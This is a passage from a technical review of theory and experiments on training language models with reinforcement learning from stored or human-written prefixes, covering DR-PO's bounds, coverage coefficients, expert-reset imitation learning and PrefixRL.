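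Chang and colleagues give settings for T and β that bring the total below any chosen gap, and they describe the number of answers and comparisons required as polynomial. But one of the coefficients, C_SFT, depends on these settings. For 53-token answers, scores from 0 to 1, a target gap of 0.1 and a C_ST of 156 (from an example below), the settings are about 14 billion rounds and β ≈ 0.00012. The proof then allows the learner's next-token probabilities to differ from the reference model's by a KL divergence of up to T·r_max/β, which is about 10¹⁴. Even if the reference model gave the most unlikely token a probability of 10⁻²⁴, no policy could differ from it by more than 55. So the limit rules out no policy, and C_SFT is one over the probability of the reference model's least likely answer. The limit is looser than it needs to be, since applying the update formula repeatedly gives r_max/β,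 without the factor T, but that is still about 8,000, far above 55. The theorem explains why the penalty for drifting from the reference model is needed, but at these settings its bound doesn't reflect any benefit from the penalty keeping the learner's text familiar.

### How the coefficients grow with length

In the theory of learning from stored data, C_ST is usually considered the mild coefficient and C_TR the severe one. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proved that C_TR can be exponentially larger than C_ST, and that a learner that has only comparisons of whole trajectories can't in general avoid depending on C_TR, because the feedback doesn't evaluate individual steps. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) nevertheless derives a guarantee that depends only on the per-step ratio and on constants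 that describe how informative the preferences are.

The distinction seems to disappear for text, although neither paper is about text. In a maze, many routes lead to the same square, so a policy can visit a square often even if it rarely takes any particular route there. A text prefix, however, records the whole route. At the final position, the prefix and the next token together are the complete answer, so the per-step ratio there is the whole-answer ratio. Since C_ST can never exceed C_TR, the two are equal. For a language model, then, a guarantee that depends only on per-step coverage would not have a smaller ratio than one that depends on whole-answer coverage.

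The whole-answer ratio is a product over tokens. Suppose the comparator gives each token of some answer a probability only 1.1 times as high as the reference model does, such as 0.55 instead of 0.50. The table shows the result for several lengths. Its last column multiplies the square root by a reward-model error of 0.016, which is the value of κ/√M, without the logarithmic factor, for 100,000 comparisons and scores from 0 to 1.

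| Length of the answer | Ratio for the whole answer | Square root | Share of the bound from C_TR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 11 | 3.3 | 0.05 |
| 53 tokens | 156 | 12.5 | 0.20 |
| 106 tokens | 24,400 | 156 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 tokens | 2.5 × 10⁴¹ | 5 × 10²⁰ | 8 × 10¹⁸ |

No policy can fall short by more than 1 when scores range from 0 to 1, so the bound is uninformative by 106 tokens. The critic's term is much worse at 53 tokens. It is 2 × 53 × 12.5 / √N, or 1,325/√N, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 176 million rollouts in each round.

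If a comparator differs from the reference model only at five decisive tokens, and is three times as likely to get each of them right, the ratio is 3⁵ = 243 whether the answer has 53 tokens or 5,000. A simpler comparator is the reference model restricted to its correct answers. If the reference model solves a problem once in 20 attempts, each correct answer is 20 times as likely under this comparator, so the ratio is 20 at any length. Setlur and colleagues use the same idea when they take their stored solutions from repeated attempts by the starting model. A model that matched this comparator would solve every such problem from the prompt alone, so even a ratio of 20 can represent a large improvement.

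The largest ratio is also a pessimistic measure. In their appendix, Chang and colleagues prove the theorem with milder coefficients, which measure how much larger the candidate reward models' errors are on one group of answers than on another. If the reward model misjudges sarcasm, and sarcasm is equally common in the comparator's and the reference model's summaries, its error is the same on both, however improbable the individual summaries are. The same appendix replaces H·log C_ST with the sum, over positions, of the KL divergence between the comparator's and the reference model's next-token distributions. For text, by the identity behind next-token training, this sum equals the KL divergence between the distributions of their whole answers, which is at most log C_TR. In the 53-token example, log C_TR is 5, while H·log C_ST is 268.

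These refinements can make the guarantee informative for long answers, but that depends on how the particular reward model and critic err, so a developer can't tell from the ratios whether it is.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes that the true scoring rule is among the candidate reward models and that, for each of the T policies that come up in training, the critic's class contains a function that exactly predicts the policy's average final score after every prefix and token. With enough rollouts, the critic becomes accurate, because its only error comes from limited data. Chang and colleagues leave to future work the case where no candidate fits.

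Agarwal and colleagues had analysed that case for a related algorithm. They separate two kinds of error in a critic. The first, excess risk, comes from fitting on a limited sample and shrinks with more data. The second, *transfer error*, is the error of the best critic in the class, the one that unlimited training data would produce, measured at the situations the comparator visits instead of those where training took place. For example, a critic too small to predict scores well everywhere may achieve its best overall fit to the training prefixes while predicting poorly on some of them. If the comparator often visits those prefixes, more rollouts of the same kind will not help. In their bound, transfer error adds a term that doesn't vanish with more data or more rounds. DR-PO's assumption amounts to setting transfer error to zero.

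The theorem's second assumption is part of the algorithm, which applies its update formula after every possible prefix, including those that no rollout has reached. This is possible in principle, because the formula gives the current policy's probabilities in terms of the reference model and all earlier critics. A computer could store every critic and evaluate all of them whenever the policy needs a token, but this would be impractical for a language model. In their experiments, Chang and colleagues instead used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that adjusts a single network in small steps on the text from the latest rollouts. The network's behaviour after other prefixes then depends on how it generalises.

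The proof relies heavily on this exactness. The lemma requires the learner to choose well after every prefix the comparator visits, from the bare prompt onwards. If the update is exact, an accurate critic is enough to improve the policy everywhere. With a real network, the many rollouts that start late in an answer may improve the late tokens but leave the early ones almost unchanged. They may even disturb the early ones, because all positions share the same parameters.

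Theorists have studied what happens when algorithms that work backwards from the end of an answer replace the exact update with a choice from a limited set of policies. The classical guarantee requires *policy completeness*, which means, roughly, that the set contains a best response to whatever the policy will do later in the answer. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that learners can't do without this condition in general, even if they can start from well-chosen places. According to *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), if the set merely contains the best policy, the best-known algorithm of this type can need a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the horizon. These results don't apply directly to DR-PO, because its theorem places no limit on the policies, but they suggest that its guarantee depends heavily on having no such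 limit.

### When people wrote the stored answers

Chang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover their summarization experiments, for three reasons. The stored answers came from Reddit users, not from the reference model. The comparisons came from a dataset by Stiennon and colleagues, not from pairs written by the reference model. And when every rollout used a reset, the published code always supplied at least the first token of the human summary. We can still infer some of what would change from the proof.

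Who wrote the stored prefixes affects the proof only through the critic's error. The critic learns from rollouts that begin after stored prefixes, and the proof transfers the critic's average error to the comparator's prefixes. If people wrote the stored prefixes, the ratio used in this transfer would compare the comparator with people instead of with the reference model. The size of the ratio depends on the comparator.

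If the comparator is the human writers themselves, the prefixes match exactly, and only the next token can differ, because the reference model or the policy chooses it during training. The ratio then covers a single token instead of being a product over the whole answer. In the example with a factor of 1.1 per token, the coefficient falls from 156 to 1.1 and no longer grows with length. Human-written prefixes are therefore better than the reference model's for a guarantee against this comparator.

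The guarantee would promise a policy about as good as the people who wrote the summaries, which may not be very useful. In ratings by Stiennon and colleagues, human-written summaries received a perfect score about half as often as summaries from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Developers who use reinforcement learning usually want the model to do better than the answers in the dataset.

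For a comparator that writes better than people do, the coefficient may be much larger, because such a policy may favor openings that people rarely use. The coefficient is infinite if the comparator uses an opening that nobody on Reddit would ever write, even a perfectly good one, and the theorem then guarantees nothing about that comparator. This can't happen with answers from the reference model, because a neural network gives every token some probability, which keeps the ratio finite for any answer. The ratio for human text also can't be calculated, since the probabilities of human text are unknown. With the reference model's own answers, a developer can at least compute the denominator for any given text.

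The reward model's errors depend on who wrote the answers that people compared, not on who wrote the stored prefixes. For methods that learn from such comparisons alone, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) derives lower bounds on the error and notes that if a different model wrote the answers, the relevant coverage is that model's. By the same logic, the denominators of C_TR and C_SFT would contain the distribution of whoever wrote the compared summaries. This could help when the writers include both people and several models, since a varied collection covers more of what a learner might write. But C_SFT is finite in the theorem because the penalty for drifting from the reference model keeps the learner close to the same model that wrote the comparisons. If other writers produced them, staying close to the reference model no longer ensures that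 the learner's answers resemble any that people have judged.

Human-written prefixes also make the exact update harder to approximate, because the network may have to generalise further. When the reference model writes the openings, they resemble what the policy will write in use, at least early in training. People may write openings that the policy would almost never produce. Training on these gives the network practice at finishing other people's summaries, and the theorem gives no estimate of how much of that skill carries over to finishing its own.

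## When does the guarantee fail on the model's own prefixes?

The guarantee for dataset resets assumes an exact update that a real network can't perform, so the network may choose well after the prefixes from which training starts but badly after its own. Its average error in training can then be small even if its loss is large when it starts from the prompt alone. Researchers in imitation learning, who mostly work with simulated robots, have studied how large that loss can get and what causes it.

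### What expert starts save

Swamy and colleagues study *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which the learner has an expert's demonstrations but no score. Training alternates between picking a scoring rule f, the candidate that most favours the expert over the current policy, and improving the policy under that rule. It looks for

min over π, max over f of [ J(π_E, f) − J(π, f) ],

where π_E is the expert and J(π, f) is a policy's average score under f. If the true scoring rule is among the candidates, a policy that keeps up with the expert under all of them also keeps up under the true one.

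Improving the policy can take a very large number of attempts. Suppose that every sequence of actions leads to a different end point, that the expert always goes left, and that each candidate rule rewards a single end point. A learner that always starts from the beginning has to try the end points one after another. With two actions and 50 steps, there are about 10¹⁵ end points. Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the learner may have to repeat the search for every new rule, because a rule can put a spurious reward on any end point.

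Starting from the expert's states removes the need to search through 10¹⁵ end points. Training first places the learner where the expert stood one step before the end, and the learner tries both actions and keeps the better one. The start then moves back one step, and the learner tries both actions again, finishing each attempt with the choice it has already learned. Repeating this back to the beginning takes only 50 choices between two actions. Swamy and colleagues prove that the number of interactions needed at each step grows only with H³·A²/ε², times a logarithm, where A is the number of actions and ε is the tolerated error. They also analyse a version that trains a single policy for all steps and starts each attempt at a random point in a demonstration, much as DR-PO does.

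A language model's possible answers branch in the same way, so a policy that must find a long proof by trial and error from the prompt alone faces the same search problem.

### What expert starts cost

Let ε̄ be the average training error. At each step, the error is the number of points that the learner's choice costs over the rest of the run, compared with the expert's, divided by H. For both versions of the algorithm, Swamy and colleagues prove that

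J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ ε̄·H²,

and that the gap can really be that large.

In one example, a wrong action at the first step sends the learner over a cliff, and it loses a point at that step and every later one. Suppose there are H = 100 steps and a policy makes this mistake 10 percent of the time but otherwise copies the expert perfectly. Its training error is 0.1 at the first step and zero at the other 99, because training error is measured only on states the expert visits, and the expert never goes over the cliff. The average training error ε̄ is only 0.001, but in use the policy loses an average of 10 points out of 100, which is exactly ε̄·H².

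If every attempt had started at the beginning, the same policy would have done equally badly, but its average training error would have been 0.1, and a bound linear in H would have covered the loss. Expert starts spread the training over all 100 steps, so the one decision that matters makes up only a hundredth of the average. DR-PO's random cut dilutes the first tokens of an answer in the same way. In its guarantee, this effect appears as the factor H in front of the critic's error, because the score there is for the whole answer instead of each step.

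Behaviour cloning has the same worst case of order H², and it needs no practice. Letting the learner finish the run still has an advantage, which Swamy and colleagues illustrate with a grid of three rows. At each step, the learner can move up, move down or stay in its row, and it earns a point whenever it is in one of the top two rows. The expert always stays in the middle row. Suppose the learner has fixed all its choices except the first. At step 2 it moves down 10 percent of the time, and from step 3 onwards it stays in its row.

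Cloning copies the expert and goes straight. One time in ten, the learner then drops to the bottom row at step 2 and stays there for the remaining 99 steps, so it loses 9.9 points per run on average. Rollouts show that this learner's best first move is up, not straight, because a later slip then only takes it down to the middle row, where it loses nothing. Cloning gets a perfect score in training by copying the expert, but that score doesn't distinguish mistakes that ruin the rest of the run from harmless ones.

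### Mixing expert starts with ordinary ones

Expert starts save exploration but can hide an early mistake, while ordinary starts expose the mistake but may need an impossible amount of exploration. Swamy and colleagues therefore propose FILTER, which uses an expert start with probability α and an ordinary start otherwise. One can lower α during training or simply keep it at 0.5. At least one of the policies that training produces satisfies

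J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ min( ε̄·H², ε̄_RL·H ).

Here ε̄_RL is the learner's average shortfall per step when it starts from the beginning, under the least favourable scoring rule. With H = 100, ε̄ = 0.001 and ε̄_RL = 0.02, the two terms are 10 and 2, so the bound is the smaller, 2 points.

The bound is weaker than it looks because the term with ε̄_RL is nearly circular. Multiplying the shortfall per step by the number of steps gives back the total shortfall from the beginning, which is the quantity being bounded. The bound also doesn't show that a mixture of starts makes either error small.

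Swamy and colleagues explain that they couldn't prove more because a learner can perform well on a mixture of two distributions without performing well on each. Errors are measured relative to another policy, so they can be negative where the learner does better than that policy. For example, a learner with an error of −0.1 on the expert's states and 0.1 on its own has an average error of zero. The standard bound on such differences depends on how flexible the class of policies is, and for neural networks it is too large to be useful.

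The experiments are more encouraging. With 25 demonstrations, FILTER found good policies much faster than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in four of five simulated tasks. In walking and running tasks, an even mixture of expert and ordinary starts worked better than expert starts alone. Swamy and colleagues suspect that the learner has to get up to speed before it can match the expert's gait, and expert starts skip that part. In large mazes, where exploration is the main difficulty, expert starts alone worked better. They advise using more expert starts when exploration is harder.

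### Learning only where the reference goes

Older research on text had already found a similar problem. In *learning to search*, a program builds an output, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence, one decision at a time. During training, one policy makes the decisions up to a certain point (the roll-in), the learner tries each option there, and another policy completes the output (the roll-out). A reference policy, built from the correct answers, can do either job. *SEARNN* (2017) points out that teacher forcing is equivalent to a roll-in with the reference policy.

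Kai-Wei Chang (not the Chang of DR-PO), Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (2015) that such a roll-in can leave the learner *inconsistent*. On some problems, as the number of examples grows, the learner's average regret in training goes to zero but its finished outputs stay worse than the reference's by a constant amount.

The proof uses a problem with two decisions. The learner first picks a or b. After a, it can pick c or d, and after b, it can pick e or f. The reference picks a and then c, but it would pick f after b. Choosing d or e ruins the output. Suppose the reference does both the roll-in and the roll-out. When training tries b at the first decision, the reference completes the output with f, so b looks as good as a. The learner may then settle on b. But the reference never picks b during a roll-in, so the learner is never trained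 to choose between e and f. If it guesses, it ruins half of its outputs, even though its training regret is zero.

Letting the learner do the roll-out doesn't always fix this. In a variant of the problem, the learner can't tell a and b apart, so it picks each half of the time. If it also picks e after b, training does register the bad result, but attributes it to the first decision. No candidate policy can do better there, and regret only measures the distance to the best candidate, so training still doesn't correct the choice after b.

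That failure depends on which decisions are trained. Learning to search adjusts only the decision at which the roll-in ends, but reinforcement learning on a language model usually adjusts every token that the policy wrote in the rollout, so a policy that reached b by itself would also learn what to do there. The problem remains for any tokens that the stored prefix always supplies. If every rollout starts after at least one token of a human answer, the policy never practises continuing from a different first token.

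In experiments by Chang and colleagues, the harm depended on how good the reference was. The table shows their results for parsing English sentences, as the percentage of words that the program attached to the right word. In the mixed roll-outs, the reference and the learner each completed half of the outputs.

| Quality of the reference | Reference roll-in, mixed roll-out | Learner's roll-in, mixed roll-out | Reference roll-in, learner's roll-out | Learner's roll-in, learner's roll-out |
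|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 89.7 | 90.5 | 88.2 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.2 | 90.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 |
| Bad | 65.4 | 89.4 | 66.7 | 87.5 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that a roll-in with the reference is always bad, but in their own table it did better when the reference was optimal and the learner finished by itself. In a second task, labelling words by part of speech, the choice of roll-in changed accuracy by at most 0.03 points. The reference did great damage when it was poor but little or none when it was good.

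According to Chang and colleagues, the reference makes training situations unrealistically good, so the learner never learns to correct its own mistakes. Suppose, for example, that a language model can either finish a proof directly or check its work first. After human openings, which are all sound, finishing directly succeeds 95 percent of the time and checking 90 percent, because checking sometimes introduces confusion. Half of the model's own openings contain a flaw, after which finishing directly never succeeds and checking succeeds 60 percent of the time. Across its own openings, the model therefore succeeds 47.5 percent of the time by finishing directly and 75 percent by checking.

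If the model can't distinguish sound openings from unsound ones, it has to treat them all the same way. Training only from human openings teaches it to finish directly, and it then loses 27.5 points in use. In this example, the model learns to check instead if at least about 15 percent of rollouts begin from ordinary starts, which prevents the failure.

### States the learner can't reach or can't finish from

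Swamy and colleagues assume that the expert's policy is among the candidates. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, drop this assumption. The learner in their setting can't copy the expert everywhere, for example because a robot has shorter legs than the person it imitates. (Misspecification also causes trouble for next-token training, but there it distorts the choice between candidates, while here it affects where practice is worthwhile.)

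They describe two ways expert starts can then fail. The learner may be unable to *reach* an expert state, as when a humanoid robot learns to complete a backflip from the halfway point but never gets to that point. Or the learner may reach the state but be unable to *follow through*. For example, a robot arm can bring a peg close to a hole, as the expert did, but fail to insert it because it has no sense of touch.

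Practice at unreachable states can lead a learner to a bad policy. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two steps, two actions and some starting points that no policy can reach. Averaged over the starting points at step 2, the wrong action has a value of 0.5 and the right one has a slightly higher value, so a learner with limited data will often pick the wrong one. If it does, the wrong action at step 1 looks much better, averaging 0.75 against 0.25 for the right one. The learner ends up with a bad policy even though the best policy is among its candidates and the starting points cover every candidate's states to within a factor of 4.

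A larger construction in the same paper adds unreachable states that look like the good ones but give the opposite final reward. Any fixed sequence of actions from a starting point then earns a reward exactly half the time. The learner therefore gets no information from the starting points and has to search from the beginning.

### Policy completeness error

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues measure how much of this trouble a class of policies will have. The measure builds on the advantage A(s, a) of an action over the policy's average choice. For a policy π and scoring rule f, the *policy completeness error* is

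E over expert states s [ maxₐ A(s, a) ] − max over π′ in Π of E over expert states s and actions a from π′ [ A(s, a) ].

The left term is the average gain from choosing the best action separately in each expert state. The right term is the largest gain that a single candidate policy can achieve over those states. Their difference is the part of the first gain that no policy in the class can achieve. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues define ε_Π as the largest value of this difference over all policies π and scoring rules f.

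For example, suppose two states are equally common and the learner, which can't tell them apart, picks actions a and b equally often. In one state, a is worth 0.2 more than the learner's average choice and b is worth 0.2 less, and the reverse holds in the other. A policy that could tell the states apart would gain 0.2 in each. Any policy in the class has to treat both states alike, so its gains and losses cancel, and the error is 0.2.

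For ε_Π to be small, the learner's class only needs a policy that gains about as much as the expert. It doesn't need to contain the expert, so a misspecified class can still have an error of zero.

Their algorithm, GUITAR (*guiding imitaters with arbitrary resets*), updates the scoring rule and then improves the policy backwards from the last step, starting from stored states. With unlimited expert data and expert starts, the average policy π̄ over n rounds satisfies

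J(π_E) − J(π̄) ≤ H·ε_Π + H²·ε + H·√(ln|R| / n),

where ε is the error left over from each policy search and |R| is the number of candidate scoring rules. With H = 100, ε_Π = 0.05, ε = 0.001, a thousand scoring rules and 10,000 rounds, the three terms are 5, 10 and 2.6 points out of 100. More practice reduces ε, and more rounds reduce the last term, which comes from having to learn the score and would disappear if a program could check the answers. Neither reduces H·ε_Π.

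Espinosa-Dice and colleagues stress that the performance loss from misspecification grows only linearly with H, but this relies on their assumption that ε_Π stays constant as runs get longer. In general, ε_Π can be as large as H. An early mistake that ruins the rest of the run makes the advantages grow with the run's length, and ε_Π may grow with them. The paper also acknowledges a related weakness, that its measure doesn't account for whether any policy can recover from a mistake, as none can after falling off a cliff.

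*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar result for the policy search algorithm that GUITAR uses. The class has to be complete only on average over the reset distribution, and any remaining error adds to the shortfall.

*The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026) shows that it isn't enough to replace policy completeness with the milder condition that the best policy is in the class. Li constructs a family of problems on which any deterministic algorithm that has to return a policy from the class needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with H, even though the starting points cover the states of every possible policy to within a factor of 4. From step 2 to the middle of each run, half of the starting points' weight lies on states that no policy can reach from the real start. From the real start, the learner earns a reward only if its first H/2 actions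 are all correct. From the other starting points, the rewards have the same distribution unless the learner guesses every remaining action that matters. With two actions and H = 100, it has to get at least 50 choices right at once, which again takes about 10¹⁵ attempts.

Li also considers a stronger kind of coverage, in which the starting points include every possible next state with a reasonable probability. The number of attempts then grows exponentially with √H instead of H. Text can't meet this condition because a prefix and a next token determine the next prefix. The ratio that measures this coverage is therefore one over the probability that training starts from that exact prefix, and it is enormous for any prefix of normal length.

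Trying out actions can take a long time, but Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show that a learner can in principle learn from the demonstrations alone if it knows how its actions change the state, as a language model does. The learner compares every pair of candidate policies on the states and actions they would produce and picks the candidate that does best in these comparisons. That candidate's shortfall is then at most proportional to three times the distance between the expert and the closest candidate. As with the statistical remedy for next-token training, nobody can carry out such a comparison for neural networks.

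### Where to start instead

If expert starts can fail because the learner can't use them, it makes sense to start from states it can use. The policy search in GUITAR competes with every policy in the class whose states the reset distribution covers. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore aim to cover the states of π*, the policy in the class that comes closest to the expert under the least favourable scoring rule. The learner can reach these states and finish from them because it could play π*.

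Nobody knows π* before training. As a substitute, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues add states from some weaker policy of the same kind as the learner, such as imperfect demonstrations by the same model of robot. How much these help depends on C_B, the largest ratio between how often π* visits a state and how often the extra data contain it. In their analysis, with N expert samples and M extra ones, the extra data help if

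C_B·(1 + √(C/(N + M))) < 1 + √(C/N),

where C is a logarithmic term for the number of policies and scoring rules. With C = 20, 100 expert samples and 10,000 extra ones, C_B has to be below about 1.39, so the extra data must match π* closely.

C_B is at least 1, so with unlimited expert data the condition never holds. The formula therefore treats the extra data mainly as a way to reduce sampling noise. It hardly reflects that some expert states are useless to the learner. The case for starting from reachable states depends more on experiments and on the argument about which policies the search competes with.

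Espinosa-Dice and colleagues ran those experiments with a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which has to walk through a small maze to a goal. The expert took the upper corridor, but that corridor was blocked for the learner, which had to take the lower one. The expert earned 1.0 for reaching the goal, and the learner could earn at most 0.9. The researchers trained learners with three reset distributions: the ordinary start, 100,000 states from the expert's runs, and 100,000 states from a policy that had learned the lower route. In ten runs of each, only learners that started from the lower route solved the maze.

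In a second version, the learner's attempts ended after 50 steps, so it never reached the second half of the maze. Over five runs, it learned faster with states from the first half than with states from the expert's whole route, but the difference was smaller than in the blocked maze.

Both tests favoured GUITAR because the extra states came from a policy that was already the best available to the learner, so the experimenters had in effect solved the task beforehand. In other tests, the extra data came from the expert's policy with some random actions mixed in, and the researchers imitated resets by having a cloned policy play the start of each run before the learner took over. The extra data helped when it improved the cloned policy. It had no visible benefit on a simulated humanoid, where cloning did badly.

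A further experiment suggests that it is not always necessary to cover everything that π* does. In a larger maze without added obstacles, starting only from states in the expert's short runs (under 500 steps) worked as well as starting from states in all of its runs, while starting only from the long runs failed. The states in the short runs were more concentrated around the goals. It is still unclear which part of a good route is worth practising.

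### The same failures in text

The experiments on unreachable states involved robots, so applying their results to language models is an extrapolation. The failures are easier to produce in text because a program can paste any opening into a model's prefix, including one the model would never write. For robots, Wu and colleagues object to resets because nobody can put a real robot in mid-air, halfway through a backflip, and they prefer methods that keep the learner close to the expert's data without them.

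One example is the old puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. A human proof starts "Colour the squares black and white". Each domino covers one square of each colour, but the two missing corners have the same colour, so the answer is no. Suppose a model without this idea starts its proof with "Colour" only once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise works through cases, which succeeds 30 percent of the time.

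If training always starts after the human's first sentence, the model may soon finish the proof nine times out of ten, but its score from the prompt alone would barely change. If the model writes that opening itself with probability 0.0001, raising its success after the opening from 50 to 90 percent increases its overall score by only 0.4 × 0.0001, or 0.004 percentage points. Only rollouts that start from the prompt alone directly adjust the probability of writing "Colour". Rollouts that start after "Colour" can affect that probability only through the parameters that all positions share.

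A language model gives every token some probability, so it can reach this opening, unlike a blocked corridor, but may do so very rarely. DR-PO's update formula shows how much that probability matters. Suppose the critic correctly predicts a score of 0.9 after "Colour" and 0.3 after any other first word. If the predictions stay the same, repeated updates raise the odds of "Colour" relative to the reference model's by a factor of at most exp(0.6/β), where β sets the penalty for drifting from the reference model. With β = 0.1, the maximum factor is 403, which raises a probability of 0.01 percent to about 4 percent. With β = 0.05, the probability rises to 94 percent. If the reference model wrote "Colour" only once in a trillion attempts, the probability would stay below one in a million even with β = 0.05.

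The critic also has to learn that "Colour" is a good first word. If it trains only on rollouts that start at the prompt, the model has to write the word by chance first, which takes about 10,000 attempts in one case and a trillion in the other. An opening with a probability of one in a trillion is in practice as unreachable as a walled-off corridor, but one with a probability of one in a hundred can be reached.

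A model can also fail because it cannot follow through on an opening it has learned to write. Suppose a human proof opens with a generating function, which turns a counting problem into algebra. The model writes such openings easily but gets the algebra wrong nine times out of ten, while its own more laborious case analysis succeeds 30 percent of the time. Next-token training on the human proof makes the opening more likely and can push the model's score down from 30 towards 10 percent. As in the three-row grid, the model's own rollouts would show that its case analysis is better for now, provided that some start early enough for it to choose the opening. Practice after the human opening is worthwhile only if it raises the success rate above 30 percent, and a model too small for the algebra may never reach that rate.

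The closest thing in text to the states of π* is probably the model's own correct answers, because the model can write their openings and has continued from them to a correct answer at least once. But there are no such answers for problems the model never solves, and those are the problems where a human opening would be most useful.

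## Do policies trained from given prefixes do well from the prompt alone?

People use a language model by giving it a prompt, so a fair test of training from given prefixes has to let the policy write the whole answer. Theory can't predict the result for a neural network, because training on the later part of an answer can help or harm the early tokens. Researchers have run such tests since 2024, and the results range from large gains to clear losses.

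### Reddit summaries

Chang and colleagues tested their dataset reset method, DR-PO, on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. In the main experiment, every training rollout continued from the opening of a human summary. At test time, the policy wrote the entire summary of a new post itself. GPT-4 compared each summary with the poster's own, and the *win rate* is the share of 600 posts for which GPT-4 preferred the model's version.

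DR-PO had an average win rate of 70.2 percent over three training runs. PPO, the same algorithm with every rollout starting from the post alone, reached 62.3 percent, and the supervised model reached 31.6 percent. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from people's choices between summaries without generating any during training, reached 52.6 percent. The reward model also scored DR-PO's summaries higher than PPO's (1.52 against 1.17), although the two policies were about equally far from the reference model. Both policies' summaries overlapped equally with the human summaries on a standard word-matching measure, so training from human openings doesn't seem to have made DR-PO's writing more like the human writing.

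Chang and colleagues also varied the share of rollouts that started from a human opening, with one training run for each setting.

| Share of rollouts with a human opening | Win rate | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (PPO) | 60.7% | 1.14 |
| 25% | 61.7% | 1.28 |
| 50% | 66.5% | 1.28 |
| 75% | 64.3% | 1.25 |
| 100% | 68.5% | 1.47 |

With 600 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, and differences between training runs add more uncertainty. The gap between the top and bottom rows is probably real, since the three-run averages show a similar gap. The order of the rows in between may be due to chance.

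The bottom row is the most informative about transfer. That policy never generated its own first token in training, yet it beat the policy whose every rollout was a whole summary. In Swamy and colleagues' simulated walking tasks, by contrast, an even mixture of starts worked better than expert starts alone. The difference may come from the supervised fine-tuning, which had already trained the model on the openings of more than 100,000 human summaries. The first token also has little effect on the rest of a 53-token summary, whereas the opening of a proof can commit the model to a method.

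Chang and colleagues then had the policies trained on Reddit posts summarise news articles, with no further training. DR-PO won 12.0 percent of the comparisons with the human summaries, PPO 8.5 percent and DPO 6.0 percent, while a model fine-tuned on news won 10.5 percent. All four lost at least 88 percent of the time, so this test shows mainly that training from human-written Reddit openings didn't make the policy worse at other material. On a dialogue task that calls for helpful and harmless replies, DR-PO had a higher win rate than PPO at all three model sizes tested, from 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

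The absolute win rates are hard to interpret because the judge is a model. In a sample judgement, GPT-4 preferred DR-PO's summary because it was "more detailed", and called the poster's version "too abbreviated". Reddit users often write tersely, so a judge that prefers detail will favour almost any trained model over them. The comparison between DR-PO and PPO is more reliable because GPT-4 judged both in the same way, but it could also reflect a difference in detail.

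### Hard problems with stored openings

Answers to hard mathematics problems run to thousands of tokens, and a model may almost never find the right opening by itself. Setlur and colleagues designed their method, PrefixRL, for such problems. They selected 1,000 problems that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had failed to solve in 512 attempts each, and then let the model keep trying until it had one correct answer to every problem. They cut each stored answer at three random points between 40 and 80 percent of its length. This gave 3,000 *prefixed problems*, each consisting of a problem and an opening, which they added to the 1,000 plain ones. The policy is trained to maximise

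Σ over prefixed problems E[ r ] + Σ over plain problems E[ r ],

where r is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

The updates train the policy only on tokens it wrote itself, so the stored opening serves as context and never as a target. Setlur and colleagues had tried using the stored answers as targets in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning on them made the model's choice of tokens nearly deterministic, which left little room for exploration during reinforcement learning. Including them in the reinforcement learning updates, with weights to correct for their low probability, made training unstable.

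The cut points matter because the chance of finishing a solution rises unevenly with the length of the opening. On five example problems, it stayed near zero until the opening contained a decisive idea, such as a particular lemma, and then jumped. An opening that stops before that idea is hardly more useful than the problem alone, and one that runs almost to the end leaves little of the solution for the policy to write. Setlur and colleagues therefore looked for opening lengths that gave the starting model a reasonable chance of success.

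### What the theorems cover

Setlur and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises the combined score on plain and prefixed problems also maximises the score on the plain problems alone, provided that every stored answer is correct and some policy in the class reproduces all of them with certainty. That policy scores 1, the maximum, on every problem, so any policy that maximises the combined score must also score 1 on every problem.

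The proof depends on the plain problems being in the sum. Without them, a policy that finishes every stored opening perfectly but fails from the prompt alone would be just as good a solution. The guarantee also covers only the 1,000 training problems, since a policy that reproduces the stored answers may have memorised them. If no policy in the class can reproduce the stored answers, the two sums can conflict. A small model might have to give up a method that works from the prompt to finish openings that use a harder one.

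A second theorem concerns the speed of learning. Its algorithm resembles the one in the DR-PO guarantee, with a critic and an exact update after every prefix. Write μ for the policy that reproduces the stored answers, π₀ for the starting model, T for the number of rounds, N for the number of rollouts per round and |F| for the number of candidate critics. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall from the best policy is at most a constant times

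√( KL(μ, π₀) / T ) + √( log(T|F|/δ) / N ).

The coverage ratios disappear because the stored prefixes come from the comparator itself. The reward model's errors also disappear when a program checks the answers.

The bound also has no factor for the length of the answer, which seems to be a slip in the proof. By the performance difference lemma, the shortfall is a sum over all H positions of the comparator's answer, but the proof uses the average, which is smaller by a factor of H. With the sum, the two terms become √(H·KL/T) and H·√(log(T|F|/δ)/N), so H multiplies the critic's error, as in the DR-PO theorem.

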